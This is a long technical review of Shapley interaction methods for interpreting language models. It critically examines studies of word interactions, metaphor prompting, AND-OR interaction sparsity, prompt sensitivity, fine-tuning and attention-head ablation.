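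The models, text source and parser stayed the same. The GPT-2 result kept its direction, so the reversal comes mainly from BERT. The published version doesn't mention the earlier conclusion or explain the change. The sentence length and the calculation both changed, and the replacement token may have changed too, so we cannot tell which was responsible.

The published correlations are also very small, ranging from −0.05 to −0.09 for GPT-2 and from −0.09 to 0.04 for BERT. A rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Singhvi and colleagues describe the relationship in GPT-2 as strong, but these correlations are evidence of only a slight tendency, which was statistically significant because the sample was large.

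Their measure is probably not the index whose name it bears. Both versions refer to it as the Shapley-Taylor interaction index and give the formula

‖φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖,

where A and B are the two tokens and the double bars denote the length of a vector. They define φ as a Shapley value. Taken literally, this would make φ(∅) zero for every sentence, because adding no tokens never changes the output, and the formula would divide by zero. But they also describe the denominator as the value for the whole sequence with nothing ablated. The formula makes sense if φ(A) is the model's output when A is absent and everything else is present. The numerator is then the length of a single discrete derivative, taken with all the other tokens present.

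The most natural reading of the 2024 version is that it computes a single derivative, with all the other tokens present. In a game of 20 players, the true Shapley-Taylor index gives that context only about 0.5% of the weight. For "not" and "good" in "not just good", the single derivative is 1, while the Shapley-Taylor score is −1.67.

The published version adds sampling over subsets of tokens but does not make clear how the averages enter the formula. Its printed weight also multiplies by the number of subsets of a given size, whereas the Shapley value divides by that number. The two versions may have measured different quantities, so this difference could have caused the reversal.

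Measuring a single derivative in the full sentence is still reasonable, since it avoids heavily masked text. But taking the length of the vector discards the sign, so the scores do not distinguish tokens that reinforce each other from tokens that are redundant. The denominator is also a problem. The researchers convert the outputs into probabilities and divide by the length of that list, which is 1 if the model puts all the probability on one token but only 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over a hundred. A change of the same length scores ten times as high in the second case, so a high score can reflect uncertainty rather than interaction.

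### Distance, idioms and parts of words

Both versions report that in GPT-2 and BERT, interactions weaken as the two tokens get further apart and as they get further from the predicted word. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant context more like an unordered collection of words. But the scores never fully disappear and the sentences are short, so the results are better evidence of a gradual decline in interaction than of a loss of word order.

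They also studied *multiword expressions*, using software that divides them into two types. In a strong expression such as "close call", the words lose their usual meanings. In a weak one such as "near miss", the words often occur together but keep their meanings. If interactions only reflected how often words occur together, both types should score about the same.

In the published version, tokens within both strong and weak expressions interact more than average in GPT-2 and BERT, and strong expressions score higher. The comparison with weak expressions makes this more convincing than a list of chosen idioms would be. The details differ in the 2024 version, where Singhvi and colleagues found the effect in BERT at all distances, but in GPT-2 only when the tokens were further apart and further from the predicted word.

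An experiment that appears only in the 2024 version suggests an alternative explanation. It used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on English, German and Turkish text. In all three languages, tokens in the same word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens. The researchers suggest that removing one of these tokens takes away little information because the rest of the word makes it predictable. They also found that scores rose with the model's prediction error. Strong expressions might therefore have high scores partly because the model is less certain of the next word near them. Neither version compares strong and weak expressions at equal levels of uncertainty.

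The same measure gave a sensible result for speech, with short stretches of sound as the players and silence replacing the absent ones. In Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, neighbouring sounds interacted more at a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than at one between two consonants. Phoneticians would expect this, because surrounding consonants change how a vowel sounds. Consonants pronounced with a more open mouth also tended to interact more with their neighbours. The test used about 20 minutes of recordings, and a few sounds did not fit the pattern, such as "g", which had an unusually high score.

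### Metaphors in newer models

Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, moved to instruction-following language models, which had to decide whether a literal sentence entails or contradicts a metaphorical one. For example, "The faculty meeting was highly aggressive" entails "The faculty meeting was a war". Half of the 1,500 sentence pairs were entailments and half were contradictions.

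For each metaphor, GPT-4 supplied a *source domain*, such as conflict, and a *target domain*, such as discussion. The existing dataset contained a short explanation of why each pair was an entailment or a contradiction. The researchers added these three pieces to the prompt in every combination and measured the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. This gives a three-player game in which v(S) is the F1 score on the whole dataset.

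Since the explanation includes interactions of all orders, every efficient index gives the Möbius coefficients. They follow directly from the published F1 scores:

| Information added | Mistral 7B, no examples | Mistral 7B, 10 examples | Llama 3.2 3B, no examples | Llama 3.2 3B, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain | −0.085 | −0.095 | −0.006 | −0.046 |
| Target domain | +0.049 | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.012 |
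| Explanation | +0.207 | +0.074 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
| Source and target | +0.047 | +0.068 | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| Source and explanation | +0.049 | +0.102 | −0.019 | +0.053 |
| Target and explanation | −0.055 | +0.017 | −0.023 | +0.029 |
| All three | +0.001 | −0.077 | +0.007 | −0.036 |

The source domain lowers the score when added alone, but it interacts positively with the explanation in three of the four settings. With ten examples, the source domain alone lowers Mistral's score by 0.095, while its interaction with the explanation raises the score by 0.102. The explanation has the largest single effect in three settings, but it was written to justify the correct label, so a model that improves with it may be taking the answer from the prompt.

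In Sengupta and colleagues' experiments, the best prompt included at least one domain 70% of the time. They conclude that information about the metaphor often helps, but six of the eight possible prompts include a domain, so we would expect 75% by chance if all eight were equally good. They also write that the explanation improves the score in all settings, but their results show this only for the two smaller models. With Gemma 2 27B, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 70B, adding the explanation alone lowered the score both with and without examples.

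The prompts with all three additions provide better evidence, since they significantly raised the score in three of the ten settings. Without examples in the prompt, they raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.903 to 0.946, although every smaller set of additions lowered it. The three-way coefficient there is +0.33, larger than any in the table. Part of it reflects an odd drop to 0.586 when the prompt contained the target domain and the explanation but not the source domain. Because the result depends so much on that one combination, it may have more to do with the prompt's format than with metaphor.

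The researchers also scored individual predictions, using phrases as players to limit the number of coalitions. With up to nine phrases and the three additions, scoring a prompt takes up to 4,096 model calls. Running about 172 sentence pairs took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, so they limited this analysis to Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the example about the faculty meeting, "a war" and its source domain, conflict or violence, had high Shapley values. Sengupta and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral reasons by mapping one domain onto another, much as people do.

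Word association could account for the scores equally well, and more simply. "War", "violence" and "aggressive" are closely associated, and a model could use that association without any mapping between domains. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), which also tests metaphor in language inference, has the subtitle "When Surface Features Matter More than Deep Understanding". Sentences in which the metaphor and the word associations support different answers could test the two possibilities. The two examples that Sengupta and colleagues discuss in detail are not of this kind, and both were chosen from predictions that Mistral got right. In a sample of errors by Llama 3.2 3B, the explanation often contributed against the correct answer.

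### Which findings have been repeated

The studies differ in the models, baselines and measures they use, so agreement between them would be informative. It is limited so far:

| Finding | Models | Baselines | Measures | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation produces a strong interaction | convolutional network, BERT | zero embedding, deletion | Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap | yes, but in chosen examples |
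| Interactions weaken with distance | GPT-2, BERT | padding; not stated in 2025 | the measure of Singhvi and colleagues | yes |
| Idioms interact more than average | GPT-2, BERT | padding; not stated in 2025 | the measure of Singhvi and colleagues | broadly, though GPT-2's pattern changed |
| Interactions follow grammatical links | RoBERTa, GPT-2, BERT | zero, padding, sampled words | Shapley interaction, Shapley-Taylor and others | RoBERTa and GPT-2 yes, BERT no |
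| Interactions show metaphorical reasoning | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | masked phrases | n-Shapley values | not established |

The effect of distance is the most secure of these findings because it held in both models and under the changes that reversed the BERT syntax result. However, the evidence for it comes from one research group using one unusual measure, as does the evidence for the idiom effect. The negation effect has the widest support across models, baselines and indices, but none of these studies counted how often it fails to appear.

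The evidence on grammar is harder to combine. Jumelet and Zuidema found a fairly large effect in RoBERTa without controlling for distance, while Singhvi and colleagues found a tiny one in GPT-2 after controlling for it. Distance may explain most of the difference, since grammatically linked words tend to be close together and close words interact more. The task could also contribute, because judging whether a sentence is acceptable depends on grammar more directly than predicting the next word does. Recomputing the exact Shapley indices on RoBERTa with word pairs grouped by distance would help separate these explanations.

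None of these findings has been tested in this way on the strongest current models. The linguistic studies of scores within a sentence go no further than Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. AIhub's *identifying interactions at scale for llms* (2026) describes the use of SPEX on an altered trolley problem that GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time, but this is again a single chosen prompt. For negation, a better test would take fairly little compute. One could take a few hundred short reviews containing "not good" or a similar phrase, replace "not" with a word such as "very" in a matched set, compute each word pair's discrete derivative in the full review, and report all the results, including the failures. At four model calls per review and baseline, 500 matched pairs of reviews and two baselines would take 8,000 calls.

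## AND and OR interactions as an account of a model's reasoning

A research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that Möbius coefficients are themselves the patterns a model reasons with. On this view, a large coefficient for "green" and "hand" means that the model has learned the phrase as a unit and uses it to predict the meaning "beginner". This is a stronger claim than the linguistic studies make, since they compared interactions with something outside the model, such as a parser's tree.

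Three studies from 2026 draw practical conclusions from this idea. They report that different models converge on the same patterns, that trivial changes to a prompt's format disturb a model's reasoning even when its answer stays the same, and that fine-tuning soon turns into overfitting.

### AND terms and OR terms

Möbius coefficients are AND terms, which count only when every word in a group is present, so they describe redundancy awkwardly. Suppose the review "superb, brilliant" scores 2 if either word is present. Each word then has a coefficient of 2 and the pair has −2, although nothing in the review is negative. Li and Zhang (2023) therefore added OR terms, which count when at least one word in the group is present, in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*. A single OR term of 2 describes the review.

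The OR coefficient of a non-empty group S is

b(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(N \ L), summed over all subsets L of S.

The OR coefficient b(S) starts from the full prompt and removes words, whereas the AND (Möbius) coefficient starts from an empty prompt and adds them. Rearranging the sum for b(S) shows that it is the discrete derivative of S with all the other words present, with its sign reversed if S has an even number of words. In "not just good", the AND coefficient of "not" and "good" is −3, which is their derivative without "just". Their derivative with "just" is 1, so their OR coefficient is −1.

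Li and Zhang prove that either kind of term alone can reproduce every output. For "not good", the two descriptions are:

| | "not" | "good" | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | −0.5 | 2 | −3 |
| OR terms only | −3.5 | −1 | +3 |

For example, when only "good" is present, the OR terms give −1 + 3 = 2. Both rows are exact, but the pair's term is negative in one and positive in the other. Li and Zhang look for the mixture of AND and OR terms that gives the most concise description.

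### Extracting the terms

The extraction has five steps:

1. Choose about ten words of the prompt and run the model on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions of them, leaving the rest of the prompt in place.
2. Split each output into an AND part, ½v(S) + γ(S), and an OR part, ½v(S) − γ(S), where γ(S) can be any number.
3. Compute the AND coefficients of the first part and the OR coefficients of the second, and adjust all the γ values to make the sum of the coefficients' absolute values as small as possible.
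4. At the same time, allow a small correction to each output, to remove noise.
5. Keep the terms whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, and discard the rest.

Li and Zhang suggest limiting the correction to 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty prompt. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a 1% limit in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* and report that the fitting takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt once the model has produced its outputs.

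The penalty in the third step works well for "superb, brilliant". The AND description has a penalty of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and the OR description has a penalty of 2, so the method returns the single OR term. For "not good", many mixtures reach the minimum penalty of 5.5. One is the AND description in the table. Another gives "not" −2.5, the AND of both words −1 and the OR of both words +2, with no separate term for "good". Both mixtures are exact and have the same number of terms, but in the first, "not" reverses the praise in "good", while in the second, "not" is strongly negative in itself and "good" counts only through the two terms it shares with "not".

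The account the researcher gets therefore depends on the starting values and the optimiser. Repeating the fit from several starting points would show how often the account changes when the input has ten words.

### Exact matching holds for any function

Zhang's group uses the term "universal matching property" for the exact reproduction of all 2ⁿ outputs, and presents this property as a guarantee of faithfulness. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* infers from this property that interactions are the detailed patterns that make up a model's internal logic.

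That inference fails because the property is an identity. Möbius coefficients add up to v(S) for any function v, including a table of 1,024 random numbers. The coefficients would reproduce that table exactly, even though no reasoning produced it. The same is true of the OR coefficients and the Fourier representation.

The empirical claim is that a few AND and OR terms are nearly enough to reproduce a model's outputs, a property called sparsity. This could have been false, as it would be for a table of random numbers. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested it on image networks, a network for 3D shapes and language models of up to 14 billion parameters. With ten words, there are 2,048 possible AND and OR terms. The average number of salient terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model and did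 not change much with model size. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997.

An R² this high means about 100 numbers can closely approximate 1,024. But the researchers compute the terms from the same outputs they then reproduce, so the R² measures compression rather than prediction on new inputs. It also includes what single words explain without any interaction. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues found that the best method using single-word scores already had an R² of 0.84. The improvement over such a baseline would better measure what the interactions add.

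### The sparsity theorem and its conditions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give conditions under which a network should have few salient AND terms. Let u(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions of m words. The conditions are:

- **Limited order:** no group of more than M words has a non-zero coefficient, for some M smaller than n.
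- **Monotonicity:** u(m) never falls as m rises, so the model is on average more confident when it sees more words.
- **Slow decay:** u(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p × u(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p. Masking words must not make the confidence collapse.

Under these conditions, the number of salient terms of a given order is at most of the order of

n^(p + δ) / (τ × |η|),

where δ is a correction to the exponent, τ is the threshold for salience, and η is the share of the effects of that order left over after positive and negative ones cancel.

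The theorem depends heavily on η because monotonicity and slow decay concern only the averages u(m), in which opposite effects can cancel. If a ten-word model meets the conditions with M of at least 3, we can add 1 to the coefficients of 60 of the 120 triples and subtract 1 from the other 60 without changing any u(m), because coalitions of a given size contain each triple equally often. The conditions still hold, but nearly all the triples can now have large coefficients. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes much weaker when effects almost cancel.

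They tested the conditions on three language models from 2022 and 2023, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each (the numbers of terms and the bounds are averages over sentences):

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Salient terms in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient terms in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
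| Upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The constant p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. Most sentences thus satisfied monotonicity, and the average counts were well below the average bounds. But the sentences that violated monotonicity were also sparse, averaging 43 to 80 salient terms out of 1,024 depending on the model, although individual sentences varied widely. The theorem does not cover these sentences, so something else must make them sparse, and it may explain the sparsity of the others too. The limit on order was also very weak, because setting M to 9 excludes only the interaction among all ten words.

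The invented review "not good" violates monotonicity because its average output rises from 0 with no words to 0.75 with one, then falls to −1.5 with both. Scoring the log-odds of "negative" instead flips the signs, so the average falls to −0.75 before rising to 1.5. Other words may smooth this out in longer texts, but a theorem about reasoning is less useful if it can exclude a case as simple as "not" reversing "good".

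Ren and colleagues list other cases in which interactions need not be sparse, including random noise in the output, OR relations among many words, periodic functions, and tasks they regard as unusual, such as judging whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. In their 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on order and require only monotonicity and a smooth change in the average output. The new bound still has η in the denominator. They measured η above 0.1 in over 96.6% of the language-model samples, with a mean of 0.376, so cancellation across all the interactions is usually far from complete.

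### How much sparsity comes from the method

The fitting makes interactions sparser. A ten-word prompt gives 1,024 equations and 2,048 possible terms. A standard result in linear programming implies that minimising the sum of the terms' absolute values always has a solution with at most 1,024 non-zero terms, even for random outputs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), which Zhang co-wrote, reports that the fitted terms were sparser than plain Möbius coefficients on real networks. The paper presents this as an advantage because a shorter explanation is easier to read, but the number of salient terms then partly reflects the search for a short explanation.

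The noise correction can also remove large coefficients. A seven-word Möbius coefficient combines 128 outputs, so changing each by 1% of the difference between the full-prompt and empty-prompt outputs can change the coefficient by 1.28 times that difference. The correction could therefore erase a seven-word effect as large as the entire difference. However, a coefficient that disappears after such small corrections was probably never meaningful.

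Thresholds pose another problem. Ren and colleagues count a term as salient if it exceeds 5% of the largest term, so one very large term can push many others below the threshold. A prompt could then seem to have fewer patterns only because one of them became stronger.

The explanations are also sparse only relative to the number of possible terms. Lou and colleagues cite a usual range of 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. For ten words, that is between 2% and 7% of the possible AND and OR terms, but 100 terms is still a long list to read. An explanation with a score for each word and each pair would have only 55 scores.

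The choice of which words to analyze may matter most. Lou and colleagues remove articles, prepositions and conjunctions, then pick ten of the remaining words at random. For open-ended questions, the prompt-sensitivity study excludes the stop words listed by NLTK, a language-processing library. That list includes "not" and "no", so in those experiments a negation would stay in the prompt as background and could not appear in any interaction. We also can't tell from ten-word games whether a hundred words would produce hundreds of salient terms or millions.

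### Patterns shared between models

Lou and colleagues compared pairs from 16 open models, including versions of Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and Phi, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each prompt and pair, they measured the log-odds of one next token that both models ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had a salient term of the same type and sign for the same words.

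Only 2 to 22 interactions per prompt were shared, compared with 58 to 78 that were not. The shared ones involved fewer words, had stronger individual effects and mostly raised the score of the predicted token. The others largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues also calculated what share of the prediction came from shared interactions, using

|shared total| / (|shared total| + |non-shared total|).

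This share was between 61% and 77% among the newer models and lower for BERT, RoBERTa and Falcon-7B. The researchers suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns, but describe this evidence as preliminary.

Some of this pattern would appear by chance. Suppose two models each had 8 of the 10 single words and 20 of the 504 possible five-word AND and OR terms among their salient terms, all chosen at random. On average, they would share 6.4 single words but only 0.8 five-word terms. Shared interactions would therefore have a lower order even if the models were unrelated. Lou and colleagues do not compare their results with such a baseline.

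The choice of token also favours agreement. If both models rank a token highly, the words of the prompt probably raise its score in both, so many terms will have the same positive sign. The formula sums the effects before taking absolute values, so dozens of non-shared interactions can add almost nothing to the total if their effects cancel. A share of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of the patterns are the same.

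The comparison between newer and older models is also hard to interpret. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in text, not to continue it, so their lower similarity may come from this difference in training rather than from weaker reasoning. The similarities across newer model families are more persuasive, because those models came from different developers but all learned to predict the next token.

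### Sensitivity to prompt format

The prompt-sensitivity study measured how interactions change when a question's format changes but its wording stays the same. It tested 50 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. The five templates differed only in details such as "Answers:" and "ANSWERS::", or "A." and "A)". The players were the words of the question and the options, and the value was the log-odds of the correct answer.

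An interaction counted as stable if it kept its sign and its size stayed between half and double the original. In selected examples where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable, but this range is not an average over the 50 models. Over all samples in which the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable.

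The study also gives each model a sensitivity score. For every interaction that is salient under at least one of two templates, it divides the change in value between the templates by the average of the two absolute values, then averages the results. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. A change from 0.11 to −0.01 therefore counts as much as one from 1 to −1.

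Scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. They were generally lower for instruction-tuned models, larger models and prompts with worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, generally had higher scores than ordinary ones. This held in four comparisons between models with similar numbers of active parameters. All four factors mainly affected interactions among few words, while those among many words remained unstable.

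We need a baseline to interpret these scores. Two unrelated numbers drawn from the same normal distribution around zero would score about 1.44 on average, and 43 of the 50 models scored higher than that. But most coefficients here are close to zero, so a salient term in one of two unrelated sets would usually be paired with a tiny one in the other, and the expected score would be closer to 2. The appropriate baseline is between 1.44 and 2, and the study does not estimate it, so a score above 1.44 does not show that a model's interactions are less stable than chance. The ranking of models is more reliable than the absolute scores, because it hardly changed across thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20 and models with lower scores also tended to give more consistent answers.

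### How small changes grow with order

Much of the instability could come from the arithmetic of the coefficients. If a new template changes each output by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, these changes build up in a coefficient just as the noise from sampled answers does. A coefficient for s words then changes by a typical amount of

2^(s/2) × σ.

Suppose that σ is 0.1 on the log-odds scale. A change of that size moves a probability of 95% by less than half a percentage point. The effect on plain Möbius coefficients would be:

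| Words in the group | Number of such groups among ten words | Outputs combined | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 45 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 210 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 210 | 64 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 45 | 256 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 3.2 |

An interaction of 0.5 between two words would usually keep its sign after this change, but one of the same size among six words would often reverse, even though no output had changed noticeably. Groups of four or more words make up 848 of the 1,023 possible groups, so harmless changes in the outputs could account for most of the instability at high orders, but much less of it among single words and pairs.

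The same arithmetic could explain the finding about low orders. If larger models respond slightly more consistently to each masked prompt, σ falls, and terms that were only partly disturbed become more stable. High-order terms remain unstable because the changes are still larger than the terms themselves. This explanation does not require a separate mechanism for learning simple patterns.

The estimate in the table depends on the assumption of independence. If a template raises every output by the same amount, the change cancels in every coefficient except that of the empty set. If it changes the effect of each word separately, only single-word coefficients change. Real changes are probably a mixture of these and less regular ones, and the sparsity fitting also affects how they appear in the final terms, so the estimate shows only what could happen.

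Rounding also contributes, because the study ran its models in 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers around 10 are about 0.008 apart. An independent error of 0.01 in each output would change a ten-word coefficient by about 0.3 but a two-word coefficient by only 0.02, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain instability at low orders. The study's description of the extraction does not include the noise correction that Li and Zhang proposed.

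Two controls would help separate these explanations. Computing the interactions twice with the same template but at different numerical precision would show the effect of rounding. The other control is to plot the unnormalised change in the coefficients against their order s. Growth close to 2^(s/2) would suggest that the changes in individual outputs are mostly unrelated.

### Fine-tuning as the removal of noise

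*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks interactions during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers. It covers seven combinations of model and dataset, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tasks involving emotions, law and general instructions. At each stage, it sorts the interactions into those that fine-tuning had removed, preserved or added.

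Most removals occurred within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions usually involved many words, cancelled each other out and did not appear in a second model with a different architecture. Many new interactions of this kind appeared later, as the gap between training and test loss grew. The preserved interactions involved fewer words, and in most cases more than half of their total strength was shared with the second model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and does so very quickly, and that collecting large datasets for it may bring little further benefit.

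The early phase is more interesting because terms were removed before new ones appeared. Any change to the weights would alter the outputs slightly and push some high-order terms across the threshold, so we should expect most of the removed terms to be high-order. But random fluctuation should create about as many terms as it removes, so fine-tuning may really make the model's responses to masked prompts more regular. If the threshold depends on the largest term, however, the count could also fall because fine-tuning strengthens a few terms, which raises the threshold.

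The conclusion about large datasets is weaker. Training lasted for 30 passes through the data, with 64 examples per step. The emotion dataset has about 58,000 comments, so one pass takes roughly 1,000 steps, and the harmful phase on this dataset consists mainly of repeated training on the same comments. A larger dataset would need less repetition, so the experiment does not show that more data would be useless.

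Zhang and colleagues also predicted tokens from each class of interaction separately, and the preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than the removed ones. This adds little to the finding about cancellation, because terms that cancel add up to log-odds near 0, which gives a probability of 50% and a loss of about 0.69 whatever the correct token is. A better control would change the weights at random until the outputs had moved as much as they do in fine-tuning, and then count the removed and new interactions.

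### The group's replies and the outside evidence

Zhang and his co-authors have anticipated several of these objections. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that small noise in the output can strongly affect high-order interactions, which is why they include the noise correction. Lou and colleagues describe 20 prompts per dataset as enough for an exploratory analysis but not for a large benchmark, and list the absence of larger models as a limitation. In another paper, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang accept that no theory guarantees that a group with a large coefficient is a meaningful concept.

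They address that last problem by testing whether interactions transfer. In the 2026 restatement by Zhang, Ren and Lou, a list of the 100 most common interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in individual photographs of people with glasses. A similar list covered 68.7% for 3D models of motorbikes. These results make it unlikely that the salient interactions are only noise. But the players were nine labelled parts, such as the nose or the front wheel, which have the same meaning in every example. Words in different prompts don't correspond in this way, so the test does not apply directly to language.

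Transfer would also not show that a coefficient corresponds to a step inside the model. Two networks that work differently inside can give the same outputs on every masked prompt, and they will then have the same coefficients. Zhang, Ren and Lou partly agree, since they describe interactions as properties of the whole network rather than of particular neurons or circuits. They regard this as an advantage because interactions can be compared across models. But the interactions only describe how outputs depend on inputs, so calling them "reasoning" overstates what they show.

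The studies are not independent of one another. Zhang co-wrote the cross-model and fine-tuning studies. Wen Shen, the corresponding author of the prompt-sensitivity study, co-wrote the sparsity theorem with him. One author of the cross-model study is affiliated with SymTrustAI, whose diagnostic platform the fine-tuning study cites as an industrial use of interactions.

Kang and colleagues, who work separately from Zhang's group, had success with SPEX on short texts, which supports the general idea that a limited number of interactions can describe a model's outputs. The earlier algorithm that relied on Möbius sparsity failed, as one would expect given that errors grow with order. On DROP questions of 32 to 63 words, SPEX left 42% of the variation unexplained. This does not refute the sparsity claim, because SPEX uses a different representation and far fewer outputs than an exact calculation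 would, but it is a reason not to extend results from ten chosen words to whole prompts.

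## Interactions between attention heads and other internal units

Interaction scores for words show how a model's output depends on its prompt, but not which parts of the network combine the words. To study those parts, researchers treat the network's components as the players and leave the prompt unchanged.

A transformer language model keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each component reads from this stream and adds its output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions, using weights that depend on their contents. A feed-forward layer usually follows the heads in each layer and applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately.

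When the players are attention heads, a coalition is the set of heads that work normally while researchers ablate the other players. Parts of the model that aren't players keep running, so even with an empty coalition the network still processes the complete prompt. The value v(S) can be the model's output on one prompt or its accuracy on a whole dataset. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, or 523,776 pairs, so most studies pick a few layers. Early work scored heads only one at a time. In 2022, for example, Held and Yang used Shapley values to find and prune heads that made a multilingual model's languages interfere with one another.

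### What ablation leaves for later layers

Like masking a token, ablating a head means putting something in its place, and later layers react to whatever that is.

*Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero. This removes even the part of the output that is the same for every prompt, which later layers may depend on after training. It can also change the size of the residual stream. Because the network normalises the stream's size before using it as each component's input, removing one head can rescale the signals of the others.

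*Mean ablation* replaces a head's output with its mean activation, as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026). This keeps the constant part of the output and removes what is specific to the prompt. Later layers then get a typical signal, though the mean may be a vector that the head never produces.

*Resampled ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. The new vector is realistic, but it may encode a wrong name or number that later layers can use. The score then measures the effect of this wrong information as well as the loss of the original information.

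As with words, the interaction depends on the replacement. Suppose that a later step multiplies the outputs of two heads. Both outputs are 3 on the current prompt, and across other prompts they move together, both being 1 half of the time and 3 the other half:

| Replacement | Both heads | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mean | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
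| Resampled, same prompt for both heads | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The last row averages over the other prompts. Resampling the two heads from different prompts would give 1 again, because their replacements would no longer be correlated.

None of these methods keeps the network close to normal when many heads are missing. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating a group of 184 of the 720 heads in GPT-2-large raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 120. Coalitions that leave out half of a model's heads could do even more damage, so interactions computed from them may describe the intact model poorly.

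### A head with a backup

Suppose a model scores 1 if head A or head B works and 0 if both are removed. The heads are redundant, like the two words in "superb, brilliant". Removing either head alone has no effect, so a researcher who only tests heads one by one will conclude that neither matters. Yet each has a Shapley value of 0.5, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

A second backup would make the redundancy harder to find. If any one of three heads is enough, the derivative of A and B is −1 without the third head and 0 with it. Their Shapley interaction is then −0.5, but testing pairs in the otherwise intact model shows no interaction.

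Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, cite earlier findings that ablating one head in a language model often leads others to act as backups and compensate. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating single heads barely changed the output on most samples, and concludes that the computation is spread across many heads. A few heads with good backups would produce the same result. The paper addresses this by ablating 75% of the heads at a time, which exposes the backups but moves the model further from normal operation.

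### Interaction without communication

Two attention heads can interact even if neither uses the other's output. Heads in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so they cannot use each other's outputs, but they can still interact through later steps. If each head adds 1 to the stream and a feed-forward unit outputs the excess of the total over 1, the unit outputs 1 when both heads are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is +1. If the unit instead output the total, capped at 1, the interaction would be −1, as in the backup example.

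An interaction of −1 between heads A and B is consistent with two mechanisms, even when the heads are in different layers. B may always perform the same function as A, or it may do so only when A's signal is missing. Both mechanisms produce the same four values of v, so they have the same value under any interaction index.

The scale used to measure the output can also create interactions, as it does for words. Accuracy is especially prone to this because a question counts as right only once the correct answer scores higher than the others. If two heads each supply half of the margin needed, they interact on accuracy even if their effects on the log-odds are additive.

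### ProxySPEX on the heads of Llama 3.1

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their method based on boosted trees, to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the US history section of the MMLU benchmark. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, treating the 96 heads in each group as players. For each group, they drew 5,000 random coalitions and set the outputs of heads outside the coalition to zero. A coalition's value was the model's accuracy on 120 questions, so each group required 600,000 answers, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

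They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and measured accuracy on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX did better than Lasso, which gives each head a single score, at every level and in all three groups. It also did better than the best of 5,000 random selections of the same size. Modeling interactions may help because of backup heads. A method with one score per head tends to keep or drop both members of a redundant pair, while one that accounts for their interaction can keep just one.

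The consistency is encouraging, but the test has only 111 questions, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Better pruning also doesn't show that any particular interaction is correct.

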